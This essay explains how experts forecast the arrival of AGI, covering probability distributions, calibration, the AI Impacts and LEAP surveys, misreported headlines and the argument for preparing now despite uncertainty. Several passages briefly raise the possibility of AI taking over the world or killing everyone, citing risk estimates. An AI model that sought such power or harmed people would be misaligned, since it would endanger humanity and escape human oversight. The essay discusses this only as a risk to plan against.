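# Expert uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, and its effect on decisions and complacency

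## What a forecast of AGI's arrival says, and where forecasts stand

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at most cognitive work. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, and the people who study its arrival most closely give dates decades apart. Many of them also give very wide ranges, so one person may consider both next year and the 2050s plausible. Governments, firms, investors and researchers have to plan in the meantime, and people disagree about how they should.

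Forecasters call a prediction of when AGI will arrive a timeline. Properly, a timeline is a probability distribution. It assigns a probability to each year in which a stated milestone might arrive, and some probability to the milestone never arriving. In conversation, people often give only a single year. Most confusion about AGI forecasts starts when someone reduces the distribution to one year without explaining how.

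### One distribution, four dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes his full probability distribution for when AGI will arrive. His milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord worked through the early-2026 version in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, but the early-2026 figures are a good example.

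The distribution rises steeply to a peak in 2028, the mode (the most likely year), and then falls slowly, with a tail that runs past the middle of the century. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by 2028. The remaining 73% was spread across "never" and the many later years, each less likely than 2028. His median, the year by which he gave even odds of arrival, was 2030; AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives it more exactly as December 2030. His 80% interval, from the year by which arrival had a 10% chance to the year by which it had a 90% chance, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

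Kokotajlo could therefore have given four different answers to "when?" from the same forecast. He gave the milestone a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2027, considered 2028 the most likely year, and gave it an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030. He put the date by which it was 90% likely to have arrived after 2050.

Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term. Kokotajlo's figures imply a 28% chance that AGI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% in later terms. No single term has a better than even chance, but the current and next terms together give a 63% chance of arrival before January 2033.

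Newspapers have already confused the mode of a forecast with its median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers in 2027. The group explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026 several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, reported that the group had pushed its forecast back. The AI Futures Project replied that the newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, or with the output of a computer model run with median settings. The group had still moved its forecast later, with Kokotajlo's median going from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. But a reader who counted from 2027 overstated the delay by about a year.

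Revisions since then have instead moved the group's medians for this milestone earlier. The medians shifted by about a year and a half in April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They moved earlier again in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave the milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

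### Calibration and the Brier score

One test of a forecaster's probabilities is calibration, which is how closely they match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each event on a long list an 80% chance, about 80% of them occur.

In an invented example, three people forecast the same ten yes-or-no events, five of which happen. Ana gives every event a 50% chance. Ben gives 80% to five events, of which four happen, and 20% to the other five, of which one happens. Carla gives 100% wherever Ben gives 80%, and 0% wherever he gives 20%.

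The Brier score measures how accurate forecasts were. It is the average, over all events, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. With *p* for the probability, *o* for the outcome and *N* for the number of events, the score is (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)². A lower score is better.

| Forecaster | Working | Brier score | Calibrated? |
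|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 gaps of 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Ben | 8 gaps of 0.2 and 2 gaps of 0.8 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Carla | 8 gaps of 0 and 2 gaps of 1 | 0.20 | No |

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, since half of Ana's 50% events happened and four in five of Ben's 80% events did. But Ana's forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the ten events to prepare for. Carla is badly overconfident, because two of the ten forecasts she was certain of were wrong. She still scores better than Ana because she could mostly tell the likely events from the unlikely ones. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster can easily achieve it without committing to which events are likely.

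*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that superforecasters, people selected for an outstanding record on short-range questions, scored 0.081 on one public leaderboard as of October 2025. Scores can be compared only between people who answered the same questions, because easy questions give everyone a low score.

A timeline can be too vague to be useful. Someone who spread their belief evenly over the next two centuries would run little risk of looking foolish, but nobody could plan around the forecast. Ord imagines a policy maker who hears Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution explained and concludes that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary, and a much better one than "four years", which most listeners would take to mean three to five. But he adds that it undersells the information in the distribution. The distribution puts a 28% chance on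 AGI arriving within one presidential term, and people insure against much smaller chances.

Measuring a forecaster's calibration requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes. AGI can arrive only once, so any evidence of calibration has to come from other questions.

### Where the width comes from

The combined range of many people's AGI timelines is wider than most of the individual ranges, partly because people use "AGI" to mean different things. Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "AGI" was once a technical term but its meaning has slipped. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers cannot name the step at which they entered the cloud, although later they can all agree that they are above it. The cloud was real enough to justify bringing a rope, but the idea of it was more useful when they were choosing a route at the foot of the mountain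 than it is at the cloud's hazy edge.

Ord thinks the haze has already begun. In February 2026, an article in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems already count as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher but accepts that the matter is debatable. For anyone who shares the article's definition, AGI has already arrived.

Ord avoids the term "AGI" in his own forecast and instead predicts when transformative AI, meaning AI with civilisation-scale effects, will arrive. He loosely describes it as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were at odds with ours, and that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away.

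Vague definitions don't explain all of the spread in forecasts, because much of it remains when everyone uses the same definition. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave dates for a milestone they call the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All three assumed that progress would be as fast as technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

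| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The experts' median dates, in the middle column, are 26 months apart. Each expert's own uncertainty, shown by the span of dates across a row, is mostly far larger: a little over 3 years for Kokotajlo, 23 for Halstead and 43 for Lifland. The three nearly agree on how soon the milestone could come, with 10% dates only five months apart, but their 90% dates differ by four decades.

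Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead work together and share a model and most of their evidence. But each enters his own estimates, for instance of how fast AI's help to programmers is growing, and much of the gap between their forecasts comes from those estimates. The rest comes from how each adjusts the result. Kokotajlo gained some confidence because three ways of extrapolating gave him much the same date, according to the fuller text of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for flaws nobody has noticed yet and a possible shortage of training data. With Halstead's estimates, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he thought too confident and cut to 60%. When a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for expert-level AI had not converged as the dates came closer, Lifland conceded that the gap had stayed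 about the same size and called this somewhat concerning.

Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo disagree, but all three see at least a 50% chance that the Automated Coder will arrive by January 2030. Lifland puts it at 50%, Halstead at 60% and Kokotajlo at almost 90%. A planner who weighted the three equally would get a probability of about two in three.

The pattern extends beyond one office. Ord reproduces 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil of the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped heavily and had the same early hump and long tail, stretched by different amounts. AI Impacts' surveys of thousands of AI researchers also give wide distributions with late tails.

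### Forecasts in late 2026

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is among the well-known forecasters who expect AGI soonest. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes the two milestones he separates. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. Under the test he has proposed for minimal AGI, a system would have to pass a suite of all the typical human tasks, and then teams with full access to its workings would have to search for months without finding a weak point.

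The Decoder reports that Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, in an interview when that was roughly two years away.

Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal's magazine in October 2026 that he expects AGI in two to three years, which would mean about 2028 or 2029. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he had said three to five years earlier in 2026, though accounts of his earlier figures conflict. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. As Kanchwala reports it, Hassabis gave no probability for his forecast, so the two to three years could be when he thinks AGI is most likely to arrive or a period in which he is nearly sure it will, which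 would be a very different forecast.

The longest dates here come from a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that puts questions to AI scientists, industry and policy people, economists and superforecasters over three years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026. AGI there means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

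- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and for the likely year if that happens. The median expert put the chance at 80%. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80%, with a median year of 2047.

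The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts consider 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), about halfway between the 50% and 75% marks. Likewise, the 25% chance by 2039 becomes 20%. Both adjusted figures are rough because they combine medians from separate answers.

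Asking panellists to predict their own panel's verdict can also obscure what they themselves expect. A person who expects AGI in 2040 might answer 2045 because they think colleagues will be slow to admit it has arrived. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has already had to correct its presentation of a similarly framed question after a critic found an error.

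| Who, and when | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, about two years before 2028 | Does the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows progress |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, no probability given |
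| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at limited cost, and most of the panel agrees | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |

Some of the gap between Legg and the panel certainly comes from how they define AGI. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so if minimal AGI came in 2028, he would expect full AGI between 2031 and 2034. That is later than Hassabis's forecast, which uses a definition that looks much more like full AGI than minimal AGI. The two men seem to agree on a date mainly because they are forecasting different milestones.

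The LEAP survey has an even cleaner comparison, since the forecasters stay the same and only the milestone changes. The panel also forecast when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The median expert gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2030. The median for nearly every task in every desk job is twenty years later, even before the adjustment for the "if".

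But different definitions don't explain the whole gap. Kokotajlo's milestone requires the skill of the best human experts, while the LEAP panel's requires only the 90th percentile. Yet his median forecast in January 2026 was December 2030, and it had moved to about mid-2029 by the time the panel answered. LEAP also has requirements about price, commercial release and recognition by the panel. Each could take time to meet, but they seem unlikely to take twenty years if Kokotajlo is right about the technology. Most of the gap looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

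The date of a forecast matters too. The LEAP panel answered in spring, before a METR report in November on how much AI was speeding up AI research. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how that report led many people to reconsider their timelines, though many sceptics remain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's earlier median was 2032 for AI that picks up any white-collar job as readily as a human does, but by mid-November he expected superintelligence, a considerably higher bar, by 2030. The LEAP experts' spring answers don't take the November forecasts into account, and it is unknown whether they would now give an earlier year than 2050.

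A minister asking in December 2026 when AGI will arrive could therefore hear "about even odds by the end of next year" from one respected source and "around 2050" from another. Careful questions about definitions and dates would narrow the gap, but the answers would still differ by years, and most of the people consulted would admit that they were very uncertain. Some decisions about budgets, laws and careers have to be made before these people agree. How should people make those decisions when forecasts differ this much, and how do they make them in practice?

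## How AI researchers express their uncertainty

Few people who have to plan for AGI see a forecaster's full probability distribution. They see a survey summary, an interview remark or a headline, each of which leaves out part of the forecast. Some problems arise earlier, when a researcher first has to turn a vague expectation into numbers.

### One milestone, two questions

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. They were about 15% of those contacted, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that it would not mainly attract people who worry about the risks.

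The milestone closest to AGI was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team asked respondents to consider only whether this was feasible, so HLMI could arrive even if no employer used the machines. The team then combined the responses into one forecast in three steps.

1. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team gave a random half of them three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. It gave the other half three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and asked how likely HLMI was within each.
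2. The team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This is a smooth curve with two adjustable settings and a long tail towards later years, and it supplies a probability for every year the person was not asked about.
3. For each year, the team averaged the probabilities from everyone's curves. If three researchers' curves gave HLMI a 5%, 10% and 90% chance of arriving by 2040, the combined curve would show 35% for 2040, although none of the three thinks that.

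In the 2023 survey, the combined curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, where it was 2060. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, that date had moved by only one year.

The 2047 date combines two very different sets of answers. Respondents who were asked to give a year for each probability put even odds 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for each year put them 34 years away. The versions were assigned at random, so the difference almost certainly comes from how the question was asked. This difference is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys, but the shift is still meaningful because both surveys combined the two versions in the same way. The date itself is much less reliable, because Grace and colleagues do not know which version gives more accurate forecasts and weight the two equally.

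The gap grows when the question is about occupations instead of tasks. Other respondents forecast when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Yet the combined forecast for full automation reached a 50% chance in 2116, 69 years later than the equivalent date for HLMI.

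Grace and colleagues call this surprising and can't fully explain it. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who forecast full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and picturing particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them not to.

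This table shows how far apart the groups' raw answers were, using medians from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis for AI Impacts. The first row comes from people who gave years, and the other rows from people who gave probabilities.

| Median answer | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
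| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers who had settled on a date would have given similar answers to all of these questions, so many respondents were probably estimating on the spot. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates, but defends collecting them, arguing that policy relies on guesses about the future anyway.

The 2023 forecasts are also outdated. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and later published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle ends "sooner than we thought". Even those responses are about two years old and predate most of the progress that led other forecasters to revise their dates.

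### What the averaging does

An analyst also has to decide how to combine the answers. Adamczewski changed several of the original choices. He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations because he considered them two wordings of one question. He also replaced the mean with the median. In the invented example above, with chances of 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
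|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, full automation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method puts the middle date for full automation at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The pooled forecast looks more certain than either set of answers it combines, even though the two sets differ by six decades. Its 20% and 80% dates are 55 years apart, compared with 79 years for HLMI and almost 800 for full automation.

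Using the median causes this because it ignores how extreme the outlying answers are, so the people who think full automation might take many centuries no longer stretch the curve. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose it partly for convenience, because it gives the same result whether an analyst combines probabilities for each year or years for each probability.

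He is far more confident about another change, which is to show how much the researchers disagree. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 1% to 60% for the chance of automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. The original charts showed a few randomly chosen individual curves and a narrow band for the statistical error in the average. A casual reader could easily mistake that band for the range of expert opinion. Respondents may not know how wide the range is either. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

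A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points, and some of the fits are bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The combined forecast barely changed, though, when Adamczewski tried curves that match every answer exactly.

He argues for pooling because readers given two dates pick one. He checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey, and seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later date for full automation. The sample is small, but the pattern is clear. Pooling also has a drawback, because a reader who sees only 2073 won't learn that the answer moved by decades when the wording changed, which may be the survey's most useful finding.

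### From the paper to the headline

News coverage of the survey followed the same pattern. VentureBeat's article gave both dates, but its headline mentioned only a 50% chance of AI beating humans at all tasks in 20 years. PYMNTS's headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, left out even the probability. The survey would equally support "could arrive by 2027", since it put the chance of HLMI by then at 10%.

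Specialists also miss details of survey questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review written for decision-makers, says the date for full automation is late because this milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey question excluded deployment, and Grace and colleagues had suspected that some respondents misread it in the same way.

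A headline can also report only the early end of a range. The headline of Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports experts as saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That wording could describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and a defence planner would want to know which.

### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

Forecasters sometimes choose a misleading year themselves. *AI 2027* takes its title from its forecasters' modal year, although Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. One critic found this slightly disingenuous. He thought a scenario for the general public should have used 2029 or 2030, partly because people would dismiss the forecasters if 2027 passed quietly.

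One of Kokotajlo's co-authors replied that a modal year is a fair choice if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. The co-author added that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that by the time he moved to 2028, the draft was nearly finished and changing every date would have taken a lot of work. The other authors accepted his year because the scenario was meant to express his view, though the co-author conceded that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a compromise year.

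Another defender compared the scenario to a project plan. Someone may expect a project to take six months and still write a step-by-step plan that adds up to four months, because the other two allow for delays that nobody can name in advance. A detailed AI scenario similarly leaves out each particular delay because it is unlikely, although some delay is quite likely.

This is a good defence of the story's pace but a weaker one of its title, because far more people saw the title than read the forecasts behind it, and a year on a cover looks like a prediction. The probabilities were published, but the note explaining that 2027 was a mode, meaning the single most likely year, came seven months after the scenario. It is also reasonable to argue that people should hear about a serious danger that might arrive early, even if it probably won't. A title such as "AI could do this by 2027" would have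 given that warning without the confusion.

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues returned to their original year, all forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this as AI so good that a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than do without it. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expects it soonest, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The change does not settle whether the original title misled people in 2025, since a forecast should reflect what its authors believe when they publish it. The update's title says that it "looks like" the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all, while its text says what is likely and attaches a condition.

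### A percentage that was not a probability

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute presented its expert panel, LEAP, with three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a helpful assistant but transforms little. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

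The institute had actually asked the panellists what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. A critic pointed out two errors in the announcement. First, the closest match can still be a poor one, so a vote for "rapid" does not mean that everything in the description has happened. Second, and more seriously, a forecast of a vote share is not a probability. A forecaster might expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

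Suppose a panellist is certain that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid descriptions, and expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. She answers 25%. She is predicting how her colleagues will vote, and would give the same answer if she were much less certain about the technology, so nobody can tell from it how likely she thinks each outcome is.

The institute accepted the criticism and reworded the result. It now states, correctly but more clumsily, that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The old wording had already spread, and in December 2025, after the correction, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still told readers of his technology blog that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of that scenario.

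Answers to later questions were easier to report. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about eight-hour software tasks in spring 2026, the median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Its AGI question still depends on the panel's future verdict, but respondents at least answer it with a probability.

### What insiders say in public

Some experts deliberately give probabilities that differ from what they believe overall. One forecaster gives about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The forecaster bases these figures mostly on a personal view, without fully accounting for what other experts think, because people who defer to each other can end up counting the same opinion several times. Fully accounting for other experts' views makes the range a bit wider and the median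 somewhat later.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training AI models there and at OpenAI. In a post that day, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. His claim is about danger and gives no date for AGI, but someone who fears such a catastrophe by 2030 must give some probability to very powerful AI before then, so softened language about the danger could also hide an early timeline.

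Coxon had worked among the people he described, and he seems to have had little financial reason to exaggerate. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. His account is still one person's report of private conversations, which outsiders can't check.

Some responses supported Coxon's account of the fear. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's AI safety work, backed the concern, then clarified that he considered current models low risk and was worried about future AI that repeatedly improves itself. Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that Coxon alarmed people without telling them what to do.

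Other evidence suggests that the fear was never very secret. Lichtenberg (2026), also in *Fortune*, counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had publicly said much the same. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Nor do AI companies always play down their timelines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The company has published its employees' expectations too. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of the Anthropic staff surveyed expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over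 half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. (The 91% is a share of people. It would be the same whether each of them was barely convinced or completely sure.)

Coxon could still be right about particular executives, since a company can advertise how capable its products will become while its leaders describe the danger in milder terms. The public record does rule out the stronger idea that insiders keep their early dates for AGI to themselves.

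Academics have had a different reason for caution, which *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised too much. Academics learned to stress present results and avoid predictions. When asked today, some of them say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough. Someone who read only the field's published papers might never learn that they think so.

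### Ways of stating a timeline

A reader of Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* asked him what a forecaster should tell a minister or a friend who wants to know when AGI will come. The reader usually says "between 2030 and 2040", which people consider hopelessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the three years by which the chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. American universities publish admitted students' test scores in much the same way, and applicants seem to understand them. But the first reader guessed that three numbers would confuse more than nine in ten people.

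Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast shows what each format keeps. The three-point version here uses his 10% and 90% dates.

| Format | The forecast in that format | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2030 | Hides the range completely |
| Three points | 10% by 2027, 50% by the end of 2030, 90% only after 2050 | Listeners must be comfortable with percentages |
| Ord's sentence | Can't rule it out before 2030, probably before 2040 | The words cover a wide range of probabilities |
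| Full curve | A peak in 2028 and a tail past mid-century | Needs a graph and time to explain it |

Ord's sentence is easily the best of these for conversation, but "can't rule it out" is too weak for Kokotajlo's figures, which put the chance of arrival before 2030 between 28% and 50%. People say the same of a 1% risk. The sentence also depends on who counts as a leading forecaster. The LEAP experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, so they would reject its second half.

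Psychologists have studied how people understand such words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives its probability terms fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a chance of at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues showed readers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. The readers' answers were generally too close to 50%, which made them too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". The error persisted even when readers were given the official definitions. They did better when the sentences included the numbers next to the words.

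Those experiments were about climate, but there is no obvious reason why "probably" should be clearer in a sentence about AI. If anything, it should be less clear, because AI forecasters have never agreed on what their terms mean. Forecasters may also worry that the public will trust them less if they give numbers with wide ranges. Jeffrey Heninger summarized the research on this question for AI Impacts and concluded that stating uncertainty in numbers in public is fine. Doing so makes people less confident in the number itself, as it should.

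The easiest improvement is to give two dates with their probabilities. The abstract of *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an early expert survey, gives an even chance of HLMI around 2040–2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Adamczewski recommends the same format for the 2023 survey. In his summary, experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. This combines words with numbers, as Budescu's results favour, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a single date.

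Two points can't show whether the experts share one wide range or hold conflicting narrow views, so a report on a group also needs to include how much its members disagree. In any format, the forecaster has to name the milestone and the date of the forecast.

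## The view that uncertainty is a reason to act now

Many people who worry about AGI think that not knowing its date makes preparation more urgent. They disagree about how likely a disaster is and about what to do, but most of them reason in roughly the same steps:

1. AGI has a real chance of arriving within a few years.
2. A great deal depends on how well prepared the world is when it arrives.
3. Useful preparation takes years.
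4. Nobody will know the date early enough to leave the preparation until then.
5. So people should start preparing now.

The argument for acting now doesn't require early arrival to be likely. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord imagines a mayor who learns that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, so the mayor carries on as if it will. Ord thinks many government ministers would treat AGI the same way if an expert explained how wide the range of dates is. It would be irresponsible to plan only for the date they prefer, even though the evidence can't disprove it, because uncertainty obliges a planner to allow for every credible date.

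In early 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI arriving in the current US presidential term at 28%, higher than the mayor's 20%. People can also choose early dates because they are convenient. A campaigner who needs an alarming deadline or a founder raising money could settle on 2027 for equally poor reasons.

Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear. He thinks it almost certainly won't clear until events are already under way, when anyone who waited will be left with only crude emergency measures.

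Comparing AGI to a volcano makes a minister's decision look simpler than it is. A mayor knows what to do about an eruption and roughly what the response would cost, and volcanologists can study past eruptions. AGI has never arrived, and people disagree about which preparations would help. These differences weaken the case for any particular measure, but they don't make ignoring the danger more sensible.

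Geoffrey Irving makes this argument most forcefully in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of Resolution. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and he thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. The 50% is a rough figure that reflects how many basic disputes about AI's future and safety remain open, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course. He therefore asks people not to let those disputes take over urgent discussions, and he wants a pause in AI development now.

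If Irving's 50% were ten times too high, the chance that everyone dies would still be 5%, so his case for acting depends less on that figure than on whether the steps above are true.

### How well the premises hold up

There is fairly good evidence of a real chance that AGI will arrive early. Ord's median is 2038, yet he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. Even the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

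Some people think even these numbers are far too high. In an online debate, one sceptic put the starting chance of superintelligence arriving in any given decade at well under 1%, and saw little evidence to raise it. The sceptic didn't count language models as evidence, arguing that they can't work out which abilities they lack and learn them efficiently. The sceptic also pointed to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 warned against exaggerated ideas about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer. Computing must have seemed to be advancing very fast at the time, but the first general-purpose electronic computer, ENIAC, was a century away.

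An opponent replied that AGI is much more likely in a decade of surprising progress than in a typical one. Lovelace's generation could reasonably have assigned an unusually high chance to rapid progress and still been 99% sure that progress would soon hit an obstacle. Another participant made a deliberately cautious estimate, starting from a 25% chance that AGI arrives in the next hundred years. Spread evenly, that is 2.5% per decade. Cutting the coming decade's share to a fifth leaves 0.5%, which the participant still considered worth worrying about.

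The replies are more convincing. This decade is atypical because some of the world's largest companies are trying to build AGI. The claim that recent progress has no bearing on AGI has also become harder to defend since METR's November 2026 report. But the debate shows how much the argument depends on the probability. A government that does nothing is plainly careless if the probability is 28%, but if it is 0.5%, the case for acting depends heavily on the size of the stakes and on whether preparation would work. The sceptic doubted that anyone can usefully research the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

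Writers usually show the stakes by multiplying a reduction in the probability of extinction by the number of people alive. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) does this for the plans of Jacob Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman has since founded an institute to bring other mathematicians into the work. Gowers calculates that if they reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, or a thousandth of the world's population.

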